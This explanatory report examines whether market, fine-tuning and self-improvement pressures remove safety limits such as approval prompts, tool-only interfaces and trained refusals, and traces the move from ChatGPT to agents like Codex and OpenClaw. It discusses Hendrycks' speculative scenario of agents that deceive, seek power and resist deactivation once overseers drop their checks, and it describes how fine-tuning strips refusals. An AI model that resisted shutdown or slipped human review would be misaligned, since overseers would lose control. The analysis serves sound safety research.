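# Do selection pressures in deployment erode deliberately limited AI designs?

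## Limited AI designs and the pressures on them

A limited design is an AI system whose makers deliberately restrict what it can do, start, know or plan for, usually for safety. Some restrictions are in the interface, such as a button that a person must press before anything happens. Others are in the system itself, as when a developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests. Limited designs are appealing because a system can't cause harm through an ability it lacks, such as sending email.

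That protection lasts only as long as the limit stays in place and people keep choosing the system. Once a system is in use, customers can switch to a less restricted rival, users can alter it, other companies can retrain it, and some systems can now rewrite parts of themselves. How often this happens, and to which limits, is partly a question about AI and partly an older one about people and machinery, since operators of trucks and factory machines have also had reasons to remove safety devices.

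### Kinds of limit

With a tool-only interface, the system gives information and a person carries out every action. For example, a car's route planner shows the turn and the driver makes it. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks itself, for example by running commands or editing files. An agent can keep part of the tool-only arrangement through an approval prompt, a request that a person confirm one action before the system takes it.

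A system with low initiative acts only when someone asks, and it stays within the request. For example, a voice assistant with low initiative sets a kitchen timer on command but does not go on to order groceries. A myopic system optimises only for immediate results and gives no weight to later effects. A simple phone keyboard is myopic in this sense because it ranks its suggestions by the chance that the user will tap one now, not by how the message will turn out. Myopia helps with safety by ruling out most long-term schemes, since a myopic system gains nothing, by its own measure, from accepting a loss today for an advantage next year.

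Two more limits concern what a system will tell people. The first is a trained refusal, where the developer trains the system to decline certain requests. A chatbot may have the skill to write a computer virus and still refuse to do it. The second is missing knowledge, where the system lacks the skill itself. If the makers of a homework helper remove recipes for explosives from its training text, a pupil who persuades it to answer still won't get a recipe. Someone can undo a refusal by changing the system's behaviour, but to undo missing knowledge they must first obtain the knowledge and then supply it.

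Every limit requires someone to give up some performance, speed, money or convenience. Approval prompts take up users' attention, and the homework helper will disappoint a chemistry teacher. Some of these losses are tiny and others decide whether a product sells at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether limits in general survive.

### Three pressures

A selection pressure is any process that keeps or copies some versions of a system more than others, whether or not anyone intends the result. Buyers and competitors exert the most familiar kind, and they can do so without disliking safety. For example, an office might find its assistant slow because it asks before every step and switch to one that asks less, and the maker of the first assistant would notice the lost sales.

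Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, also puts pressure on limits. Both the maker and others can do it, and if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its internal parameters, the maker cannot control how others fine-tune it. A fine-tuner may remove a limit deliberately or lose it while training for something else. For example, reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. If only finished tasks are rewarded, a system that pauses to ask questions or does only what was requested can earn less reward than one that keeps going.

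Self-improvement adds another pressure, because a self-evolving agent changes its own parameters, memory, tools or working procedure based on experience. People may still choose the test that decides which changes stay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry points out that the designers of one experimental agent set its coding benchmarks. But self-improvement will tend to remove a limit that lowers the score unless the test also rewards the limit.

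These pressures amount to selection only if versions differ, some succeed more than others, and the successful ones are copied. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions for living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued that AI systems will meet them too. The copying can be loose and need not resemble biological reproduction. In one of his examples, Chrome's design spread through a rival company, because Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on the technology beneath Google's Chrome, which had displaced Microsoft's own Internet Explorer.

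Selection stalls without variation among products. A law that requires the limit in every product leaves buyers no unlimited version to switch to and competitors none to imitate. A single dominant supplier has a similar effect. Hendrycks describes such a world in a short fiction where one trustworthy laboratory sells AI to everybody, so its researchers' intentions shape most or all of the systems in use. He thinks this is highly improbable, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt a general model to suit themselves. He also cites Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, according to which a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. A limit can still disappear when variation is low, because a legislature can repeal the law and a sole supplier can remove the limit for all its customers in one update, without any selection among versions.

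### How fast a limit disappears: an illustration

The following small model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that limited and unlimited versions of some system compete, and that in each cycle the unlimited ones grow by a factor of 1 + g relative to the limited ones. A cycle might be a product release, a yearly purchasing round or a round of fine-tuning. The letter g is the growth advantage that comes from dropping the limit, so it reflects the limit's cost as the people doing the choosing feel it. The odds of finding a limited version (limited versions divided by unlimited ones) then fall by that factor every time:

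odds after n cycles = starting odds ÷ (1 + g)ⁿ

If limited versions start with 90% of the market, a ratio of 9 to 1, the two kinds have equal market shares when (1 + g)ⁿ reaches 9. That takes about 10 cycles if g is 25% and about 110 if g is 2%.

So if nothing else intervenes, selection eventually removes even a limit that causes only a small disadvantage, but this can take a very long time. The length of each cycle can matter more than the size of the disadvantage. With yearly purchasing rounds, 110 cycles would take more than a century, and much else would happen first. A self-evolving agent might go through 110 rounds of changes in days.

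Making unlimited versions scarce delays their spread but does little more, as long as somebody can copy the few that exist. At g = 25%, cutting their starting market share from 10% to 0.1% means they take about 31 cycles to reach half the market instead of about 10. A law works better if it also lowers g, through fines or lost licences that make unlimited versions less attractive to own.

So far nothing has gone wrong in this imaginary market. Now let removal of the limit add a probability q, per cycle, of an accident that costs L, with L measured in multiples of one cycle's business. The expected extra loss is q × L per cycle. Whoever removed the limit bears a share s of it, and the rest falls on customers, bystanders or the public. For that person or firm, removal stops paying once its own part of the expected loss exceeds the gain, and so the limit survives if

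g < s × q × L

Suppose removing a limit brings a gain of g = 0.02 per cycle and a probability q = 0.001 per cycle of a loss L = 50. The expected loss is 0.05 per cycle, more than twice the gain. If the remover bears all of the loss (s = 1), the limit survives. If the remover bears a fifth of it (s = 0.2), its own expected loss is 0.01, which is less than the gain, so the limit is removed. The threshold is s = 0.4. For society as a whole, the expected loss exceeds the gain at every value of s.

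Two complications make firms more likely to remove the limit. First, a loss of fifty cycles' business would bankrupt many firms, and a bankrupt firm stops paying, so s tends to drop for the largest accidents. Second, the condition assumes that the decision-maker knows q. If q is one in a thousand, a firm that runs one unlimited version for 110 cycles has about a 90% chance of never seeing the extra accident. A firm that never sees it notices only the gain from removing the limit, and competitors who copy whatever seems to work will remove theirs too. The risk affects the decision only if someone foresees the accident or collects reports from many firms.

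### Does competition favour weaker constraints?

Hendrycks thinks selection pressures erode deliberately limited AI designs. In a scenario he labels speculative, people give AI agents broad goals with side-constraints, such as not breaking the law. Some less responsible companies choose weaker constraints, such as not getting caught. Agents with weaker constraints have more options and do better when the extra ones help, though they may seldom use them. Human overseers check the output carefully at first, but after they find nothing to correct for months or years, their employers drop the checks to save money. Firms and countries that resist these changes lose ground to those that don't. The scenario goes beyond the loss of limits and ends with a population of AI agents that deceive, seek power and resist deactivation.

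His historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He contrasts Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose explicit rules people could inspect, with the deep-learning systems that replaced such programs and that even their makers do not fully understand. The change did sacrifice transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees. But the transparency came with the method; nobody had added it as a safeguard. Giving it up also brought an enormous gain (a very large g, in the terms above), because deep learning could do things that hand-written rules never managed. The case is evidence that developers will give up a safety-relevant property for a huge improvement, but it is weak evidence about whether they would remove a deliberate limit to gain 2%.

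In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and selection under that control can produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. AI systems are in the same position, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were ever to "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision.

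They also dispute that competition by itself makes products less safe. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and disasters are very expensive for airlines. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, legal settlements over security failures helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They argue that nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that rival suppliers would cut corners. They admit that AI differs in two respects. It has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail, whereas engineers can do so for a reactor, and its inner workings are largely opaque to the people who build it.

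As an answer about selfishness this seems to me to be beside the narrower point about limits, where the domestication picture cuts both ways.

Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Customers who want an assistant that finishes the job without asking will help select for assistants that don't ask. The two sides are therefore closer on limited designs than their titles suggest: a limit lasts if the people doing the selecting want it or if someone penalizes them for its absence, and both were true in aviation.

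*Evolvable AI*, by the theoretical biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Their objection to the domestication argument is that open weights make copying easy and let users, hobbyists and competitors all do the selecting. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, however many there are. Countless farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan, and the crops developed in different directions because the farmers wanted different things. This is a fair reply to the worry about selfishness, but it is less reassuring about whether a deliberate limit will last, because a single breeder who removes the limit from an open-weight model can publish the result for everyone else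 to copy.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers judge a complex system by its behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic failure. They add that usefulness trades off against controllability. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders worked for millennia without any idea of genetics. That is true, but a bad litter of puppies does far less harm than a catastrophic AI failure. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators who wanted to act on the breeder and ecosystem categories would still need measurable thresholds to distinguish them.

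Eric Drexler makes the most hopeful argument for tool-only and low-initiative designs in *The Resource Frame*, published in AI Prospects. He argues that developers select AI for its usefulness to people, and that this process doesn't require systems to start things on their own. In his view, systems that respond when prompted remain workable at every level of capability. Large organisations already divide planning, deciding, carrying out and monitoring among different teams, and AI could serve in each role while people keep the decisions. Drexler claims only that some such architecture works. For a limit to survive in a competitive market, buyers must also lose little by choosing that architecture over an agent that skips the decision points. Critics of tool-only designs have long doubted this, arguing that tools turn into agents. Drexler himself worries that selection will favour systems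 very good at giving people what they appear to want, and this concern applies to any limit that people find annoying.

### When firms calculate

It is hard to tell from evolutionary arguments how large these effects are or when they reverse. Economists have modeled the problem with firms that look ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that each hold an AI system that may be unsafe. A company can deploy at once, which reveals whether the system is safe, or wait for a period and run tests, which may miss a flaw. The company that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. A company whose system is unsafe is liable for only part of the harm to society, so the model has a counterpart to s. Waiting to run tests is a delay and not a limited design, but both give up some business now for less risk.

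One result is a race to the bottom, in which both companies deploy early even though they would jointly earn more by waiting. In an example using the model's formulas, each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability equals the profit from a safe system (counted as 1), both periods count equally, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. Tests are perfect, so deploying early teaches the companies nothing extra. Early deployment then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 in expected profit minus 0.55 in expected liability). The first mover gains 30 extra percentage points of market share, but these have value only if both systems prove safe, because otherwise the companies don't compete later.

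If the two systems share all their flaws, both are safe 45% of the time and the gain is 0.135. That exceeds the early loss of 0.10, so each company deploys early whatever the other does. If their flaws are independent, both are safe only about 20% of the time and the gain shrinks to 0.06. Neither company then wants to deploy early alone, but if one expects the other to do so, it gains by joining in, because they would split the loss at 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race driven by fear of missing out. Similar technology makes the race more likely, which is an uncomfortable finding because the industry builds so many products on a few base models.

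The opposite distortion appears when the companies' systems are alike and the tests are poor. Each company can then learn from a rival's launch without taking the risk itself, because if the rival's system fails, the company's own would probably have failed too. Each therefore has a reason to let the other go first, and fewer deploy than would maximise their joint profit. In the case Choi and colleagues work out most fully, as the probability of danger rises, the market moves from a race to this mutual waiting, and then to a state in which nobody deploys early. By the same logic, a firm might keep a costly limit for a while to see what happens to a competitor that dropped it.

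Their treatment of liability also shows that s should not always be 1. For a single company, private and social incentives agree when liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the consumers' benefit, with profit again counted as 1. If consumers gain as much as the company does, the right liability is half the harm. A company that paid for all of the harm but received only half of the benefit would be too cautious, and would keep some limits that do the public more harm than good.

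The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, in which firms racing to build AI with general human-level abilities divide their resources between speed and safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The problem lies in q as much as in s, because one firm's restraint removes little of the risk if someone else will take it anyway. However, a firm can give its rivals reason to slow down as well if it credibly commits to a slower and safer course, rather than adopting a limit it can quietly drop.

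### Erosion and replacement

A limit can disappear without any loss of safety. We call it replacement when someone removes a limit but another safeguard provides the protection instead, and erosion when someone weakens or removes a limit and nothing of similar protective value takes its place. For example, parents who take the lock off a kitchen cupboard because they have moved the bleach to a high shelf have replaced a limit, while parents who take it off because it sticks have eroded one. Counting the limits that disappear would not separate the two cases, and neither does the selection model above, since it tracks only the share of versions that still have the limit.

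It takes some care to tell whether a substitute works as well as the limit it replaced. The substitute may prevent frequent small accidents but not rare large ones, and the people who chose it usually have an interest in calling it equivalent.

Four questions apply to each case. What disadvantages did the limit have, and for whom? Could only the maker remove it, or could any customer or anyone with a copy do so? Who was harmed when something went wrong? What, if anything, replaced the limit?

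## Tool AI: from a 2012 proposal to agents that act unasked

People argued about the tool-only interface for a decade before there was a mass-market product to test their arguments on. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that wanted to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the range of human abilities) safe by giving it the right goals. One of his complaints, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the easier option of a system that works out what to do and then simply tells people.

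Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. It compares several routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. No score in the program rises when the driver follows its advice, so nothing in its design favors misleading anyone.

Karnofsky generalised this into two steps. Tools and agents both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the available data. A tool then displays A, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought most or all modern software allowed this, and he expected AGI to work the same way by default.

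Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) sketched it as a few lines of code that build a scoring rule from the user's request, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action with the highest score. Tallinn objected that anyone could turn this into an agent with a trivial "master" program that repeatedly requests the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy but doubted that people would want to do it. Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

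Tallinn also predicted that groups with rival systems would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered. He worried instead that the owner of a very powerful tool could use it to develop weapons and take control without ever letting it act alone.

By 2012 Karnofsky had an answer for people who said that a race for power would produce agents anyway. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to win such a race would be ignoring ordinary prudence and would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a large concession, because a tool-only design gives no protection against people who decline to use it. He also pictured a few reckless programmers, but the pressure eventually came from millions of customers who wanted to stop copying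 and pasting.

The limit he proposed was also flexible. He allowed the system a small set of safe actions for gathering data and would have let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year and disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct their stability without asking permission, and factory robots and trading programs also act directly. He argued that software that makes suggestions seems typical because it is the software people see. In most other cases, programmers have left the human out because human advice was too slow or added too little.

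Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan makes it safe. An accurate explanation of why the chess program Deep Blue moves a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a far more capable system recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists may be unable to check the claim. Telling the system to make its plans understandable creates other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system truthfully predicts that the patient will die soon, and the patient reads this and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

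Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might be the best design, but he denied that it was the obvious one or that it would avoid the hard work of specifying what the system should do. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had written about question-answering AI, pointed out that a tool's summary of its plan might leave out a serious drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

The remark about memory and stability control matters most to whether the limit survives. It describes programmers weighing the drawbacks of the human step against a benefit, which suggests that their decision will vary by product.

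### Gwern's economic argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen turned that remark into a general prediction. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, he argued that tools lose to agents because they are worth less to customers and end up less intelligent.

The economic half begins from what customers want. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and would skip the driving as well if possible. A person who stands between the answer and the result costs money, takes time and makes mistakes. Gwern's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which human players may consult chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, and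 people retreated to preparing openings in advance. (Another of his examples is YouTube's recommender.)

He measures the loss of speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. Let h be the share of the original time that human review takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes k times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

If review takes half the time (h = 0.5), a machine ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and an infinitely fast one makes it twice as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, while its competitors measure their delays in microseconds.

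The law also implies that, if nothing else changes, a human check that was tolerable with slow AI becomes steadily harder to justify as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes five minutes of machine work and five of review. Dropping the review makes the job twice as fast. Once the machine work takes half a minute, the job takes 5.5 minutes with review and 0.5 without, so dropping the review makes it eleven times as fast. The advantage g in the earlier model therefore grows as the AI speeds up.

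The formula applies only if someone reviews every job before the next one starts. If a reviewer checks one job in ten, the average time per job falls to one minute. Running several agents in parallel removes the waiting, but one person who spends five minutes on each job can still check only twelve an hour.

Skipping review also lets mistakes through. Suppose the review catches a harmful error in 1% of jobs, and each error would take ten hours to repair. Skipping the review then saves five minutes per job but adds an average of six minutes of repairs. A firm that understood this would keep the review until the error rate fell. Gwern would reply that it will fall, and that people are poor reviewers because they stop checking once they trust a system. Drivers already follow satellite navigation without much thought. But poor reviewing also counts against tool AIs, because a person who carries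 out every suggestion without reading it adds no protection.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that a system that can choose what to look at next learns more efficiently than one limited to a fixed dataset. Medical researchers who can stop a trial as soon as the result is clear often need a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial requires. Experimenters who take extra measurements where they are most uncertain can gain 50% or more over spreading measurements evenly.

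Neural networks make similar choices. Attention mechanisms concentrate computation on the most relevant parts of an input, and training methods can select useful examples, set the speed of learning or even design the next network. Gwern counts all of these as actions. He argues that the same algorithms that learn to act in the world can learn to make these choices, so the best agent will also think better than the best tool.

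I think this argument proves less about tool-only interfaces than it appears to. Every leading chatbot uses attention mechanisms, yet a chatbot with them can still produce only text. A tool-only design restricts actions that affect other people, such as sending an email, but not the system's choices about where to spend computation. The argument works better for actions in between, such as searching the web or running a short program to check a sum. These reach slightly outside the system and improve its answers, so a chatbot allowed to take them will beat one that isn't. A developer who only wants better answers therefore has a reason to give a chatbot tools.

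Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose to do nothing except communicate. Since the tool's possible behaviours are a subset of the agent's, the agent's best behaviour must be at least as good as the tool's, and better where action helps.

This is mathematically correct. Gwern names two assumptions: the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and it operates for long enough to make up for what it loses by experimenting. The proof also compares the best member of each set, while a customer gets whatever behaviour the training produced. An ideal agent would recognise the jobs in which the risk of a rare accident outweighs the saving, and avoid them. A real agent may not, and the buyer can't easily tell beforehand whether it will.

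The proof leaves out accidents and several other drawbacks of letting an agent act. The firm may be liable to anyone the agent harms, and it loses the chance that an employee would notice something odd before carrying out the step by hand. A system with the password to the company's bank account also needs logs, tests and protection from fraudsters, even on days when it does nothing, because it could use the account. A system without the password needs much less of this, so the two are not equivalent even if the first has learned to leave the account alone.

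Gwern acknowledges these drawbacks. He writes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He also expects customers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". His essay therefore claims that markets are pushed toward agents, but leaves open how fast a given market moves or whether it ends up adopting them.

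### Bounded services and reasons to keep control

Eric Drexler set out his hopes for systems that respond when prompted in a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that buyers value AI for its services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. In his view, a collection of task-focused systems can provide these services, including the development of new ones. Nobody therefore needs a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and he called the practical incentive to build one "surprisingly weak". Some of the services can still be agents, as long as their tasks stay bounded.

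Drexler also disagrees with Gwern's view of human review as a delay. He thinks it is often part of the product. In design work, for example, much of the job is finding out what the client wants, and an architect who skipped that step would finish sooner but deliver the wrong house.

Drexler agrees that speed will push people to give AI direct control in missile guidance, financial trading and other "tactical" tasks, but he sees strategy as different because the stakes are higher and decisions are less urgent. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options equally well, and a person loses little by choosing among them. If a fast reaction might be needed, people can approve it in advance. For example, American planners revise nuclear strategy over decades, though it provides for an almost immediate counterstrike.

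But most office work lies between missile guidance and nuclear strategy. Fixing a bug in a program can take hundreds of small steps, none of them strategic, and by Drexler's reasoning people would happily hand those over. His argument therefore gives much more reason to expect people to keep choosing the goals than to expect them to keep the tool-only interface. Even about goals he was cautious, since he thought people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it. In 2023 he acknowledged that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might make general agents more directly accessible than he had thought.

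The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a more commercial reason for optimism. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human direction. They predict that people and organisations will keep control of much more advanced systems, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of ordinary jobs. Businesses have a reason to keep control because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't know what will come after the advanced AI they describe.

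Their notion of control includes much more than having a person approve each action. A company can also restrict what an agent has access to, monitor it, audit its work afterwards and shut it off when something looks wrong. They predict what this report calls replacement, so the tool-only interface could disappear completely without refuting them, provided these measures replaced it.

According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two were among the coauthors of a later paper that proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging. Unreliability gives businesses a reason to hold back. Even if an agent completes nine jobs in ten, a manager needs to know whether it will complete the same job again.

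### From chat to action on request

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it was close to a pure tool. It couldn't search the web, open a file or send a message, and users had to act on its answers themselves. Some of these limits existed because the product was immature, not because OpenAI chose them as safeguards, so lifting them is weaker evidence that deployment erodes deliberate limits.

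The arrangement lasted less than four months. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. A week later the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 model a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step, fed the result back and repeated the cycle. Auto-GPT was almost exactly Tallinn's master program. Richards needed only ordinary access to the model, so in practice OpenAI could never have maintained the tool-only limit alone.

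People were enthusiastic about agents well before agents were useful. Auto-GPT became famous within weeks, but it often got stuck in loops, and OpenAI withdrew plugins in the spring of 2024. Demand was not enough for agents to succeed in 2023, because the models were too unreliable. For about two years, that unreliability did more than any safety policy to keep AI products limited to chat.

Better products arrived in 2025. In January, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser by clicking and typing, and in July it built the same ability into ChatGPT. In April, it released Codex, an agent for programming and other computer work that users could at first run only by typing commands. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, the shift began in earnest at the start of 2026, when "normal people" began to let Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a program called OpenClaw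 read and write files, manage calendars and control web browsers. The reporter had been wary of giving agents such access after years of covering cybersecurity, but now used them to file expense reports and book haircuts.

### Acting unasked

All these products still wait for a request, so they drop the tool-only interface but keep most of the low initiative. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, does the reverse. It researches overnight without a new question, drawing on the user's earlier chats and, with permission, on email and calendar, and presents a set of short updates in the morning. It only informs, so a user who likes its restaurant suggestion still has to book the table.

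OpenClaw gives up both limits. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first released it in November 2025 under another name, and it became popular at the end of January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and can send messages and change files. Its "heartbeat" feature runs the AI model every half hour by default to read a checklist and decide whether anything needs doing. OpenAI's Codex app, released in February 2026, included a milder version, in which users schedule recurring jobs and the results wait in a queue for someone to review.

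These products act unasked only in a limited sense, since none of them sets its own goals from nothing. A user who schedules a report for every Monday has made a standing request. The heartbeat goes further because the model decides at each wake-up whether to act, although the checklist still directs its attention.

Adoption of this third stage is much harder to establish than its dates. OpenAI first offered Pulse only on phones and only to subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. OpenClaw collected more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but stars are bookmarks and weak evidence of use. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to postpone work on Pulse, advertising, and agents for shopping and health, and to concentrate on improving ordinary ChatGPT. He was responding to pressure from Google's Gemini, so in this case competition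 delayed work on AI that acts unasked. Several technology companies also told employees to keep OpenClaw off their work computers because of security concerns. Interest in such agents continued, however, and OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026.

### What the Codex figures measure

The evidence for action on request is far better. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how people used Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026. They compared individual accounts, outside organisations' accounts and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that no researcher read them. Some results cover all the accounts, while others rest on samples ranging from 4% of users for task type down to 0.1% of individual users for task difficulty.

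The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. The apparent size of the shift to agents depends heavily on whether one counts people or output tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model generates.

| Population | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
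| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

These figures imply that an individual Codex user generated at least about 20 times as many tokens there as the average active user generated on ChatGPT. For organisations the multiple is about 10. Part of the difference comes from heavy users' enthusiasm, but agents also use more tokens because they write out plans and commands, read the results, and revise files that don't work. If an office asks a chatbot a hundred questions and gets 500-token answers, then gives an agent one programming job that takes 50,000 tokens, the agent has produced half of the office's tokens in response to one request out of 101. The agent may have saved a week of work, or it may have used most of those tokens on its own mistakes.

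Codex use looks more modest when averaged across users. In organisations, engineers as a group generated 88.3% of their tokens in Codex, but the average share per engineer was only 26.8%. That average counts every engineer equally, including the many who hadn't used Codex at all. For legal staff, the group share was 17.6% and the average share per person was 1.9%.

The products don't divide neatly into tool and agent, either. ChatGPT can search the web and run code, and in the week before 11 June it used at least one such tool in 21.9% of turns (a turn is one request and the response to it). Codex did so in 60.3% of turns and used no tool in the other two-fifths or so. Counting every Codex token as agentic and every ChatGPT token as chat therefore misclassifies some of each. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy, since a quick web search may be part of an ordinary conversation.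 Even so, about a fifth of ChatGPT turns now involve tool use, which the November 2022 version was not capable of.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Codex, and the message that work is moving to agents encourages customers to move theirs. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors who also hold university posts, and company staff reviewed the paper. Some of the findings are unflattering, such as the figure of under 1%, which makes them easier to believe. OpenAI's interest probably shows more in the paper's emphasis on tokens than in its numbers. The study also leaves out competitors' products, so someone who chats with ChatGPT and programs with Claude Code is counted as only chatting.

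OpenAI's workforce is an especially poor guide to what other people would choose. Its staff have no usage limits, know the product well and work near the people who build it. In the legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of tokens was close to zero in January 2026, reached about 20% in early April and climbed to roughly 75% within a month. During the same period, OpenAI was working to adopt Codex across the company, with training sessions and regular feedback. The 99.8% figure shows how far a workforce can shift when it faces almost no obstacles and its employer encourages the change.

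OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* puts Codex's share at 64% among business customers in June 2026, which agrees with the study but comes from the same company's records. Its more useful finding is that the gap between top and typical firms widened. Firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. OpenAI infers that many of the typical firms still use simple chat assistants, which suggests that the middle of the market is changing slowly.

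The study by Johnston and colleagues provides little evidence about agents that act unasked. It excludes non-interactive runs, such as those in batch scripts, from its measure of running time, and it doesn't report separately on work that an agent began by itself.

### Which prediction did better?

Gwern best predicted the direction of change. Developers connected chatbots to the outside world as soon as they could, customers paid for the result, and the heaviest users adopted agents first. His stronger claim, that tools are unstable because agents will outcompete them, is so far true of programmers and within OpenAI. But three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, more than 99% of its individual users had not used Codex in the previous month. Codex use had grown fivefold in five months, so that figure may not last, but there still seems to be a market for tools.

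Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separated. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its agents run on the same underlying models and differ in how the company puts those models to work. But the separation also made the limit easy to remove, because programmers can add back the execution step they left out. Karnofsky was wrong about the temptation to do so, since many reasonable people want systems that act for them, such as cars that drive themselves.

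Drexler's picture fits how people delegate. They hand over bounded jobs, often large ones, but still choose the jobs themselves. Individual users tend to make their biggest request first and follow it with smaller corrections. In May 2026, the first turn of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take an experienced person over an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also has some support. According to OpenAI, leading firms set rules for where agents may operate, what information they can see, when they may act and how people review the riskier decisions. This is a supplier's description of its best customers, so it is evidence that such controls exist, but much weaker evidence that they work as well as having a person carry out every step. The record of approval prompts is a better test of how well they work.

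For most of the public, agents have supplemented chat. Organisations outside OpenAI use both, though output is shifting towards agents. Agents have largely displaced chat only inside OpenAI. The tool-only limit has eroded more than the chat format because chat systems now have tools too. A person who has never opened Codex may still be using a system that browses and runs programs.

Low initiative has held up better, probably because customers gain less from dropping that limit. An agent that carries out a request saves the user work they already had to do. An agent that acts unasked has to guess what the user wants done, and when it guesses wrong, someone has to notice and undo the work.

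## Coding agents that ask permission before each action

Claude Code is a program that writes and edits software on a developer's own computer. When Anthropic first released it in February 2025, it could read a project's files without asking, but before it changed a file or ran a command, it showed the developer what it was about to do and waited for a yes or no.

A coding agent can do harm that a later review of its code won't reveal. It can delete a folder, send a password file to a stranger, or empty a database that the developer forgot was connected. An approval prompt can prevent such an action, but only if somebody reads it before approving.

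### How the default changed

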